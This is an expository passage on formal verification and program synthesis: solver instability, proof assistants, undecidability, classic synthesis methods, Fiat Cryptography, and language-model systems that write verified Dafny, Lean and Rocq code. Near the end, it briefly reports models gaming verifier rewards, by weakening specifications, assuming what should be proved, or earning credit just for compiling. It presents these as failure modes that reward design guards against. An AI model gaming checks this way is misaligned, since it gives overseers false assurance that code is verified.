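Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured this effect on 60,000 versions of solver queries, where versions of the same query differed only in the order of their statements. The researchers called a query unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if at least 5% of its versions finished and at least 5% ran out of time. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the query. With Z3, 29% of the queries in one difficult set were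 unstable. One query took nearly 16 minutes in its original order and almost no time in another. The queries came from other kinds of program analysis and from a solver competition, so the rates may differ for Dafny or Verus. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes Verus as usually more stable than similar tools.

Proofs in Verus can still be unstable. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved to a newer version of Z3, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects. Large projects have thousands of verification conditions, so even a small share of unstable ones means regular repairs. A time-out can make the verifier reject a correct program, but it can't make it accept an incorrect one.

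### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant separates the search for a proof from the check. In Lean and Rocq, a finished proof is an object that the user can store and check again. Here is a small one in Lean, for a step in the proof of `Maximum`. If an earlier element x is at most m, and m is less than a new element y, then x is at most y:

```
theorem step (x m y : Int) (h₁ : x ≤ m) (h₂ : m < y) : x ≤ y :=
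  Int.le_trans h₁ (Int.le_of_lt h₂)
```

The first line is the theorem, with its assumptions named h₁ and h₂. The second line is the proof. `Int.le_of_lt` is an existing theorem that turns a proof of m < y into a proof of m ≤ y. `Int.le_trans` combines proofs of x ≤ m and m ≤ y into a proof of x ≤ y. The kernel works out what the whole expression proves and compares the result with the theorem. If the two assumptions were swapped in the proof, `Int.le_of_lt` and `Int.le_trans` would be applied to the wrong inequalities, and the kernel would reject the proof.

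Few people write long proofs in this form; most use tactics instead. For example, the user could replace the second line with `by omega`, which runs a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. The tactic searches for a proof and builds an object of the same kind, usually a much longer one, which the kernel checks the same way. The kernel rejects faulty objects, so a bug in the tactic could get a false theorem accepted only if the kernel also had a flaw or the tactic added a false axiom. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, but Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on.

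Isabelle reaches the same result differently. It descends from LCF, a system that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that the programming language ML began as LCF's language for writing tactics. In systems of this family, "theorem" is a protected data type. Only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, and each applies one rule of logic. Tactics can call these functions in any order but can't create theorems without them.

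Users of proof assistants often write programs as recursive functions and prove them correct by induction. For example, `Maximum` might return the only element of a one-element list and, for a longer list, the larger of its first element and the maximum of the rest. The user proves that the function is correct for one-element lists, and that if it is correct for the rest of a list, it is correct for the whole list. The assumption about the rest of the list takes the place of a loop invariant. In harder cases, the user has to find a stronger claim to prove by induction, which is much like finding an invariant. To verify programs with loops, the user can define precisely what each statement of the programming language does and then prove Hoare's rules as theorems.

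### The two routes compared

| | Automated program verifier | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The solver fills in most steps, and the programmer adds invariants and hints | Tactics fill in some steps, and the user or a model writes the rest |
| Expressiveness | Best for statements about numbers, arrays and similar data | Almost any mathematical statement, including theorems about whole programming languages |
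| What the user must trust | The generator of verification conditions, its built-in facts and the SMT solver | The kernel, the axioms and the definition of the programming language |

According to Galois' *Formal Methods*, Rocq and Isabelle are hard to learn, while tools that check conditions written next to the code are much easier for programmers. The difference in expressiveness is smaller than the table suggests, because Dafny users can also state general theorems and prove them by induction. But solvers do badly with some common mathematics, such as products of two variables, and Dafny users then have to write out the proof steps too.

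The difference in trust is larger. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code, and researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Some solvers can produce a proof along with the answer "unsatisfiable", but Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers don't check these proofs. A Dafny file contains only hints for the proof search, so anyone who wants to confirm the result has to run the search again, which may fail.

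Sundance, a solver by Shah and colleagues, is meant to reduce this problem. It has about 13,600 lines of code and produces a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. In their experiments, a separate checker confirmed all of these proofs except one, which timed out. The gain in trust is only partial, because the checker can call other SMT solvers for some steps, and nothing checks the translation from code to formulas. Sundance also solved fewer queries than Z3. On a set of Verus queries that its developers hadn't used while building it, it solved 90.2% within a minute, compared with 99.8% for Z3. That comparison favours Z3, because every query came from a project whose developers had already used Z3 to verify their code.

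Proof assistants can use automated solvers without relying on them to be correct. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends a statement to outside provers, including SMT solvers, and uses their answers to build a proof that Isabelle's own kernel checks.

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

No mechanical procedure can determine, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. Mathematics has the same limit. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement follows from the axioms of mathematics, but in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that none exists.

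Suppose an algorithm `Halts(p, x)` could always correctly determine whether a program `p` stops on an input `x`. We could then write a program `Contrary` that takes the text of a program `p`, calls `Halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes but stops if the answer is no. When `Contrary` runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what `Halts` returns. `Halts` is therefore wrong about `Contrary`, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so no such algorithm can exist.

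An algorithm that could decide whether any Hoare triple is true could be used to implement `Halts`. The triple {true} C {false} means that if C finishes, false holds afterwards. Since false never holds, the triple is true exactly when C never finishes. For the same reason, no tool can both find a suitable invariant for every loop that has one and correctly report when a loop has none.

The result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program can't be proved correct. Many restricted kinds of question have a method that always works, such as questions about sums and comparisons of whole numbers in which no two variables are multiplied together.

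Finding a proof is hard even when one exists. A computer could eventually find it by checking every possible text in order of length, but with an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, far too many to check. If there is no proof, the search never ends, and nobody can tell from how long it has run whether it will find one.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof. For programs, this follows from the argument about `Halts`. Take any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a machine can check. Suppose the system could prove that a program runs forever whenever that is true. A computer could then run any program while searching for a proof that it runs forever. Eventually the program would stop or the computer would find a proof, so the computer could do what `Halts` was supposed to do, which is impossible.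 So for any such system, some programs run forever but the system can't prove that they do.

A proof checker doesn't have to search, because whoever wrote the proof has already chosen which theorem to apply, which value to use, and where to split into cases.

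## How programs were synthesised before language models

Unlike a proof checker, a synthesis tool has to search for both a program and a reason it is correct. Before language models, researchers kept this search manageable by limiting the kinds of programs and specifications their tools could handle. They used four main methods.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the computer produces |
|---|---|---|
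| Reactive synthesis | Rules about a controller's inputs and outputs over time | A controller, or the answer that none exists |
| Deductive synthesis | A specification and axioms about its subject | A program extracted from a proof |
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | A specification and a partial program or grammar | A program of the permitted form |
| Stepwise refinement | A high-level description and proved transformations | Efficient code |

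### Controllers as winning strategies

Church's problem, posed in 1957, is to find a method that takes a logical specification of a circuit, decides whether any circuit can meet it on every input, and builds one if so. Such a circuit is a reactive system, meaning that it runs indefinitely and responds to inputs as they arrive, whereas `Maximum` reads its input once and stops.

Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Each client can send a request (r₁ or r₂), and the arbiter answers with a grant (g₁ or g₂). In temporal logic, where □ means "at every step" and ◇ means "now or later", the specification is:

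```
□ ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)       never grant both clients at once
□ (r₁ ⇒ ◇ g₁)      answer every request from client 1
□ (r₂ ⇒ ◇ g₂)      answer every request from client 2
```

Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between a system and its environment. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A winning strategy for the system is a correct controller, because it satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. If the system has a winning strategy, it has one that needs only finite memory and can therefore be implemented as a circuit.

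For a specification in temporal logic, the procedure is:

1. Translate the specification into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the inputs and outputs step by step and tracks whether they satisfy the specification.
2. Use its states as the positions of a game.
3. Compute the positions from which the system can force a win.
4. If the starting position is one of them, return the winning strategy as a controller. Otherwise, report that no controller exists.

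For a rule such as "never grant both clients", step 3 starts with the set of all positions that obey the rule. It removes every position where the environment has a move that the system can't answer without leaving the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. From any remaining position, the system can obey the rule forever. Rules about what must happen later need several such computations, nested.

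One arbiter that meets the specification ignores requests and grants each client the resource in turn. A designer who wants grants only after requests must add that to the specification. Other specifications are impossible to meet even though they contain no contradiction. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) gives the example of an arbiter whose clients may keep the resource forever. If the first client never releases it, the arbiter can never serve the second, so the designer must add the assumption that clients eventually release the resource. Reactive synthesis can therefore expose a faulty specification before anyone writes a program.

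The main limit is the time synthesis takes. In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner showed that in the worst case this time grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That expression is 65,536 for n = 4, is over 4 billion for n = 5, and has 309 digits for n = 10. Pnueli explains that one exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) notes that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth on all specifications. Pnueli recalled that the result "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time".

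Practical tools came from restricting the problem. Some accept only specifications in a smaller logic called GR(1), which takes much less computation to solve. Others search only for controllers below a chosen size. Finkbeiner reports that such methods produced an arbiter for AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for communication within a chip, and a driver for an Intel network controller. But no algorithm can solve the problem in general for systems of two or more processes that each receive different inputs. Most of this research also assumes finitely many states, which rules out ordinary programs with lists of any length. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that Church didn't explicitly require a finite number of states.

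### Programs extracted from proofs

Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, treated synthesis as theorem proving. The user gives a precondition P(a) on the input a and a relation R(a, z) that the output z must satisfy. The tool then has to prove:

For every a, if P(a), then there is a z such that R(a, z).

The proof must be constructive, meaning it must show how to find z. A proof that only derives a contradiction from the assumption that no z exists doesn't give a program.

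The whole-number square root from the previous section shows how this works. Given n ≥ 0, the tool must find a z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². A proof by induction goes as follows. For n = 0, z = 0 works. For a larger n, suppose z is the root of n − 1, so z² ≤ n − 1 < (z + 1)². If (z + 1)² ≤ n, then n is exactly (z + 1)², and z + 1 is its root. Otherwise n < (z + 1)², so z is still the root. The proof gives this program:

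```
root(0) = 0
root(n) = let z = root(n-1) in
          if (z+1)*(z+1) <= n then z+1 else z
```

The proof's induction becomes recursion in the program, and its two cases become a conditional. The proof that a root exists also shows that the program is correct.

The program is slow, however, making a million recursive calls to find the root of 1,000,000. Another proof uses the root z of n/4, rounded down, and shows that the root of n must be 2z or 2z + 1. Its program needs only ten recursive calls. Both proofs establish the same theorem, so a tool that accepts the first proof it finds may produce a program too slow to use.

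In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (1981), Manna and Waldinger derived a harder program, which makes two expressions identical by substituting for their variables. But according to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the method needs a complete specification and axioms for every concept in it. The tool also has to find the right induction by itself. In *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (2024), Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware explain that fully automatic tools therefore handle only limited classes of programs, such as database queries or programs that manipulate linked data in memory.

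### Guessing a program and checking it

Another approach is to propose a program and then check it. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, the programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and the tool fills in the missing pieces to meet a separate specification. Syntax-guided synthesis replaces the sketch with a grammar that defines the permitted expressions. The user also supplies a formula that must hold for all values of its variables, as defined in *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Raghothaman and Udupa, 2014).

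Many of these tools use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It relies on the fact that finding a program that works on a few inputs is much easier than finding one that works on all of them. The algorithm is:

```
tests := {}
repeat:
  find a permitted program f that is correct on all inputs in tests
  if there is none, stop and report "no solution"
  ask an SMT solver for an input on which f is wrong
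  if there is none, stop and return f
  add that input to tests
```

Each counterexample rules out the current candidate and every other program that is wrong on the same input.

Take the task of finding a function f that returns the larger of two integers. The specification is that f(x, y) ≥ x, f(x, y) ≥ y, and f(x, y) equals x or y. Suppose the grammar allows x, y and conditionals of the form "if E ≤ E then E else E", where each E is again a permitted expression. If the tool tries the shortest expressions first, the search takes three rounds:

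| Tests so far | Candidate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | Wrong at (0, 1), where it returns 0 |
| (0, 1) | y | Wrong at (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | if x ≤ y then y else x | Correct on all integers |

Filling each blank in "if _ ≤ _ then _ else _" with x or y gives sixteen conditionals. Only two pass both tests, the one in the table and "if y ≤ x then x else y", and both are correct. *Approaches for Synthesis Conjectures in an SMT Solver* (2014) uses the same example to illustrate a version of the method that runs inside an SMT solver.

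A different grammar can make the search longer or even prevent it from succeeding. If the grammar also allows 0, 1 and addition, the constant 1 passes both tests, because the right answer is 1 each time. Adding the input (0, 0) as a third test rules out that constant. The expression x + y passes all three tests but fails at (1, 1).

If the grammar allows addition but no conditionals, there is no solution. Every permitted expression equals ax + by + c for some whole numbers a, b and c. The input (0, 0) requires c = 0, (1, 0) requires a = 1, and (0, 1) requires b = 1. The result at (1, 1) is then 2 instead of 1. The basic loop may run forever, because it can always try a longer expression. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) presents a way to detect unsolvable problems automatically and illustrates it with the same four inputs.

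The number of candidates also grows very quickly. The grammar with only variables and conditionals has 18 expressions over two variables if conditionals can't be nested. The maximum of three numbers needs a conditional inside a conditional, and allowing one level of nesting gives about 50 million expressions over three variables and about 4.6 billion over four. Tools can skip many of these, for example by keeping only one expression from each group that gives the same results on all the tests. But a program like `Maximum` also needs a loop, so the tool must either find an invariant as well or check only arrays up to a fixed length, which gives a weaker guarantee.

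### Refinement by proved transformations

Stepwise refinement starts with a specification, a clear description of the desired result, and transforms it into efficient code in steps, each with a proof that it preserves correctness. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes an early system, DEDALUS, which repeatedly applied rules to a specification until it became a program.

The Kestrel Institute, a research organisation, has built several general-purpose tools of this kind, including KIDS, Specware and the more recent APT, which works inside the theorem prover ACL2. Kestrel's *Our Research* lists applications such as garbage collectors, an operating system for smart cards, and network software for HACMS, the DARPA aircraft programme. Kestrel says synthesis can often be fully automatic when a tool is limited to one domain.

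Fiat Cryptography, a tool from MIT, is the most widely deployed example. It generates code for arithmetic on numbers of several hundred bits, which browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key. A processor typically handles 64 bits at a time, so the code splits each number into several digits. The fastest split depends on the processor and on the prime number the cryptographic method uses. Experts used to write separate code for each combination, and proofs about that code were just as repetitive. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, cites a project that needed 27 times as many assertions for the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the multiplication algorithm was the same.

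Their tool proves the general algorithm once and then specialises it. For addition, the steps are:

1. Define addition on lists of digits of any length, and prove in Rocq that the value of the result is the sum of the two inputs. At this stage, digits can be arbitrarily large.
2. Fix the number of digits, for example at three, and simplify. The recursion over the lists disappears, leaving n₁ = a₁ + b₁, n₂ = a₂ + b₂ and n₃ = a₃ + b₃.
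3. Calculate how large each variable can get. If a₁ and b₁ can both be as large as 2³¹, n₁ can reach 2³², which is just too big for a 32-bit variable, so the tool gives it 64 bits. If a₂ is at most 2³¹ and b₂ at most 2³⁰, n₂ fits in 32 bits.
4. Print the result as C code.

Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes this way. In their test of Curve25519, a common method of key agreement that uses the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, their best version took 152,195 processor cycles, compared with 151,586 for the fastest handwritten assembly code. For P-256, another widely used curve, handwritten assembly was about twice as fast. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), later researchers reduced such gaps with a program that searches for faster instructions and a verified checker that confirms they compute the same function.

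Google adopted the generated code in BoringSSL, its cryptographic library, and shipped it in Chrome from version 64. Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all HTTPS (encrypted web) connections opened by browsers used it. In *Fiat Cryptography*, Chlipala (2022) put the share at "probably over 95%". Both figures come from the tool's developers, and the code does only a small part of the work in each connection.

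It isn't clear that Google adopted the code because of the proofs. BoringSSL's developers could also generate a 32-bit version for P-256, which they had never bothered to write by hand. Their new 64-bit code for Curve25519 was more than twice as fast as the old, although it combined generated code with handwritten code that used lookup tables. Chlipala left open whether formal methods had made the difference or "folks just wanted a new kind of compiler".

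The proof also does not cover the program that runs in the browser. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because the C compiler had translated it incorrectly. Engineers edit some of the generated files by hand, according to BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* (2025). They use a validator to check edited assembly code for functional correctness, but rely on unit tests for some of the changes. *GCD* (2026) also reports that BoringSSL uses a handwritten routine for the extended greatest common divisor. Fiat Cryptography contains a proved version, but nothing formally connects it to the code in BoringSSL.

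### Why success stayed narrow, and what remains in use

Cryptographic arithmetic is unusually well suited to synthesis. Its specification is ordinary mathematics, experts already know good algorithms, and the specialised code has no loops. Its developers also had a strong reason to write a library of about 38,000 lines, because the same few operations protect a large share of web traffic. Someone who wants a booking system for one clinic would have to write a complete specification of appointments, cancellations and access to records, then supply a grammar or transformations that suit it. That could easily take longer than writing the program. If they made the grammar more general to avoid this work, the number of candidate programs would grow enormously.

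Language models can propose a plausible program without a grammar or template, but restricting the form of programs is still useful. In SynVer, a system by Mukherjee and colleagues, one language model writes a C program and another helps to prove it correct in Rocq. SynVer rejects programs with loops and requires recursion instead, so that the function's own specification can replace a loop invariant. It also rejects calls to functions that have no specification. With these restrictions, it produced verified programs in three domains that had previously needed separate deductive tools.

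The older algorithms are still in use. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) combines GR(1) with syntax-guided synthesis to build controllers without a fixed limit on the number of states.

The counterexample-guided loop has carried over most directly to language models. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) notes that many methods can supply its candidates, since the verifier checks every one. A language model can therefore replace the search through a grammar, and current systems that send a verifier's errors back to a model work similarly. A tool that searches a grammar in order of program size will eventually reach a correct program if the grammar contains one, provided each check finishes. Systems that rely on a language model lose this assurance, because the model may keep repeating the same mistake, and its failure doesn't show that the specification is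 impossible to meet.

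## How language models write code and proofs

A system that produces verified code with a language model typically works like this:

1. The model receives a formal specification, often with instructions and a few solved examples.
2. It writes a candidate, which is either code with annotations for a verifier such as Dafny or code with a proof for a proof assistant.
3. The system runs the checker on the candidate.
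4. If the checker accepts the whole candidate and the specification is unchanged, the system returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which writes a new version.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a candidate passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts and reports failure.

Suppose a model first writes `Maximum` without a loop invariant. Dafny reports that it can't prove the postconditions. The model adds the invariant that m is at least as large as every element before position k. Dafny now reports that a[i] might lie outside the array, because nothing limits k. The model adds 1 ≤ k ≤ a.Length, and now only the postcondition that m is an element of the array fails. The model adds an invariant for that, and this fourth version passes.

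Unlike the counterexamples in the older loop, error messages don't rule out later candidates. The model may misread them or undo an earlier repair.

The loop by itself may also achieve little. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes C programs and their specifications from prose and checks them with Frama-C, a verifier for C. They counted a result as a success only if the specification covered at least part of the task and Frama-C proved that the program met that specification. On 164 short programming tasks, a single attempt succeeded 9 times (5.5%). In 142 cases, the result was invalid before any proof could begin. A repair loop with generic instructions succeeded 22 times (13.4%). With added guidance on the kinds of code and annotations that Frama-C handles well, the loop succeeded 73 times (44.5%). On another set of 70 tasks,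 a single attempt and the loop with generic instructions each succeeded 31 times, while the guided loop succeeded 56 times.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.05 and k = 60, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 would therefore nearly always solve the task within 60 attempts, and nobody would have to read the failed ones.

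Generating candidates until one passes works only if the checker is sound, meaning that it rejects every faulty program. Suppose a system uses tests instead, each faulty program has a 1% chance of passing them, and the system returns the first program that passes. If 5% of the model's candidates are correct, about 16% of the programs the system returns are faulty. If only 0.1% are correct, about 91% of the returned programs are faulty.

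The assumption of independence is less realistic. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche et al., 2025) trained a small model on Dafny code and tested it on 782 programs with their annotations removed. The model solved 55.8% of them with one attempt each and 56.9% with ten. If each attempt had an independent 55.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved more than 99.9%. Claude 3 Opus, an older but larger model, gained more from ten attempts, rising from 53.8% to 67.8%, but this is still far below what independent attempts would give.

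One reason is that p differs between tasks. A model that always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 5%, and making 60 attempts at each task doesn't raise that rate. On an unfamiliar task, each failure is evidence that p is low. In a repair loop, attempts also depend on each other because each one starts from the last candidate. A useful error message can raise the chance of success, but a mistaken idea can carry over from one version to the next.

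### Adding annotations to finished code

The Dafny project's website describes dafny-annotator, a research prototype that gives the model a very limited task. The code and specification are already finished, and the model only suggests annotations. In each round:

1. The model proposes five annotations without saying where they belong.
2. The tool tries each one everywhere in the method that the syntax allows.
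3. It keeps the first annotation that Dafny can prove, even if the method as a whole still fails.

The tool stops when Dafny verifies the method or after five rounds. For the square-root program shown earlier, the model only has to suggest r² ≤ N, and the tool determines that it belongs at the loop.

This search is simple and takes little compute, but it can use a round on an annotation that is true but useless. It also adds annotations one at a time, so it misses pairs of invariants that Dafny can prove only together. The tool solved 13 (15.7%) of the 83 programs that fail without annotations, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with no special training for the task.

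### Writing code that is easy to prove

A system that also writes the code can choose a form that is easier to verify. Wang and colleagues use the example of a C function that finds the first position of a value x in an array. One version moves a pointer along the array and returns as soon as it finds x. Many C programmers would write it that way, but Frama-C timed out trying to prove it. Another version uses an array index and stores the result in a separate variable. Frama-C proved all 24 of its verification conditions because the invariants could refer to those variables directly. This version is slower because it continues to the end of the array after finding x.

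SynVer applies the same idea more strictly by replacing loops with recursion and allowing calls only to functions with specifications. Its model, GPT-5 mini, followed these rules in all 43 test programs when the prompt stated them, but in only 18 when it didn't.

SynVer then builds a proof in Rocq. A handwritten tactic does the routine steps first. For each goal that remains, the model suggests up to five tactics, and Rocq tries them in turn. SynVer discards a tactic if it causes an error, leads back to a goal that is already open, or produces a goal more than twice as long as the old one. If the model classifies a goal as unsolvable, SynVer goes back a step and tries another route. It gives up after 50 exchanges with the model.

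It fully verified 34 of 48 programs. Mukherjee and colleagues examined the other 14 by hand and found the code correct in every case, so only the proofs had failed. To find out what each part of the system contributed, they compared several ways of proving 42 of the programs:

| Method | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Rango, an existing prover based on machine learning | 3 |
| Tactician, another such prover | 6 |
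| SynVer's handwritten tactic alone | 10 |
| Language model, with the tactic used only at the start and no backtracking | 23 |
| Full SynVer | 30 |
| Extended handwritten tactic, with no language model | 36 |

The language model tripled what the original tactic could prove, but a tactic extended by a human expert proved even more. The expert spent about 100 hours on the extended tactic and developed it from proofs of some of the same programs, so it might do less well on new programs.

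### Coding agents and lemmas

In SynVer and dafny-annotator, fixed software decides what the model works on next. A coding agent makes more of these decisions itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mike Dodds, a computer scientist at Galois, tried it on a research paper he had co-written in 2009 about programs whose parts run at the same time.

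Dodds had the agent write a plan for translating the paper into Lean and then directed it stage by stage, writing almost no Lean himself. The agent first stated each theorem with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean provisionally accepts in place of a proof. Later it replaced the placeholder with an attempted proof, ran Lean, read the errors and revised the proof.

The agent got about halfway through the plan and produced 2,535 lines of Lean. It occasionally finished a large task in one go, but fairly often it got stuck on an error and kept trying similar fixes, especially after a change to a basic definition. The most damaging mistakes were rare misunderstandings that Lean did not flag as errors. The agent wrote them into its comments and then relied on the comments. Dodds thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. He was still impressed, because a year earlier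 no tool could have done this for someone without the expertise.

Before this trial, Dodds had installed models designed to prove single theorems, and they hardly helped. He also needed to choose definitions, break large theorems into lemmas (smaller theorems that the main proof uses) and work out why a proof had failed. At one point, a theorem turned out to be false because of a data type chosen earlier. The agent had to replace the type and rework the definitions and proofs that used it. It succeeded on the second attempt, under close supervision.

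Splitting a proof into lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a proof has ten parts and the model gets each right half the time. It would write a complete proof correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. If the checker can accept each part separately, the model needs about two attempts per part, or twenty in total. But any attempts to prove a false or useless lemma are wasted.

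In 2026 Anthropic used a team of agents built on Claude Code to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. By Anthropic's account, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. They generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

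Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and the links between them. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Many could work at once because a proof can use lemmas that have been stated but not yet proved. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could find existing lemmas instead of proving them again. In Dodds's trial, a person had chosen each stage of the work, whereas these agents made most of those choices themselves. The model was also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the platform.

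Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs a separate project to prove the theorem in Lean, checked the result independently. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran a tool that compares a finished proof with a trusted statement of the theorem, and that the proof passed.

### Training on verified programs

Models have far fewer verified programs than ordinary programs to learn from. Bakšys and colleagues note that GitHub has orders of magnitude less code in Dafny than in popular languages, and that many of the Dafny programs have incomplete proofs. One remedy is to have a model write new programs and filter them with a verifier.

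Dafny-annotator did this with GPT-4o for $10, producing 699 programs that compiled and 1,107 annotations that Dafny had proved, though Dafny could verify only some of the programs completely. It turned each program into exercises by removing the last annotation, training the model to restore it, and repeating this until none were left. Training on human-written programs alone had raised Llama 3.1's score from 13 of the 83 test programs to 17. Adding the synthetic programs raised it to 42 (50.6%). Code Llama improved from 5 to 33 with the human-written programs but gained nothing from the synthetic ones.

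ATLAS, the system by Bakšys and colleagues, produces complete verified programs. It starts from about 12,800 programming-contest problems with Python solutions and tests. A language model writes a Dafny specification for each problem, and the system checks it against the tests. The model then writes code and a proof, and may not weaken the specification to make them pass. This produced 2,751 verified programs.

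The researchers got 19,385 training examples from these runs by using the intermediate steps as well as the results. In some examples, the model has to write a program that meets a given specification, and in others it has to add missing annotations. In more than a third, it has to repair a failed attempt.

Training Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the examples raised its score on the 782 programs without annotations from 32.4% to 56.9%, with ten attempts per program. Dafny verifies 26.9% of these programs with no annotations, so the model accounted for only 5.5 percentage points of the score before training and 30 after.

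On a test where the model also had to write the code and specification, its score with five attempts rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. The score was 58.4% when the researchers produced the training data without checking specifications, and 59.6% when they left the test cases out of the training. Neither omission made much difference to the score on the annotation test, where the specifications are given.

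### Rewarding models for proofs

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A verifier can supply the scores automatically. In *Re:Form* (2025), for example, a model wrote specifications for existing Dafny code and received a reward when Dafny could prove that the code met them.

The simplest reward is 1 if the verifier accepts an attempt and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight independent attempts all fail 66% of the time.

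*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving partial credit. For each kind of requirement, such as postconditions or safety checks, the method calculates the share that the verifier can prove. The score is a weighted average of these shares. When the model writes the code, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has two of each, and the verifier proves one postcondition and both safety checks. The program scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof earns two extra points. An attempt that alters the specification, or tells the verifier to assume what it should prove, scores lower than any honest attempt.

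The model works as an agent and has up to 20 turns per task to run the verifier, run the program and submit its work. When it submits a program, a second model, trained only to write annotations, also tries to complete the proof. The table shows how often a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen succeeded on Dafny programs it had not seen in training.

| Training | Annotations for existing code | Code and proof |
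|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference only when the model had to write the code too. Without the second model, the result for code and proof was 88.7%. The figures for the trained models are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues reported the version from each training run that did best on the test programs.

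Training this model to imitate finished solutions made it worse, although similar training had greatly improved the ATLAS model. The ATLAS model started with little ability in Dafny, so it had more room to improve. Its training data also included failed attempts and repairs, whereas Ma and colleagues used only finished solutions for this comparison.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run with about 200,000 calls to Dafny. The reward rose quickly, but programs could earn partial credit just by compiling, so the increase did not necessarily mean that the model was getting better at the original tasks.

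Ma and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training helps with ordinary software. Their model had to fix real faults in Python projects and, for each one, write a small separate program that captured the required behaviour and prove it correct. The share of fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the training also rewarded the model for passing such tests, so it's unclear how much the proofs contributed. Without the second model's help, there was no clear upward trend.

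### Whether skill in mathematics carries over to software

AI systems have had more success with proofs in mathematics than with proofs about software, and several companies hope that skill in the first will carry over to the second. It may not, because the two kinds of proof are hard for different reasons. A mathematical proof may need an ingenious idea about objects whose definitions have been stable for decades. Most steps in a proof about a program are elementary, like the two cases for `Maximum`, but a large program needs a huge number of them. These steps depend on definitions of the program's data formats, libraries and programming language, many of which change whenever the program does. *Clever* (2025), which presents a benchmark for verified code, adds that mathematics has no well-studied counterpart to generating code that is verified by construction.

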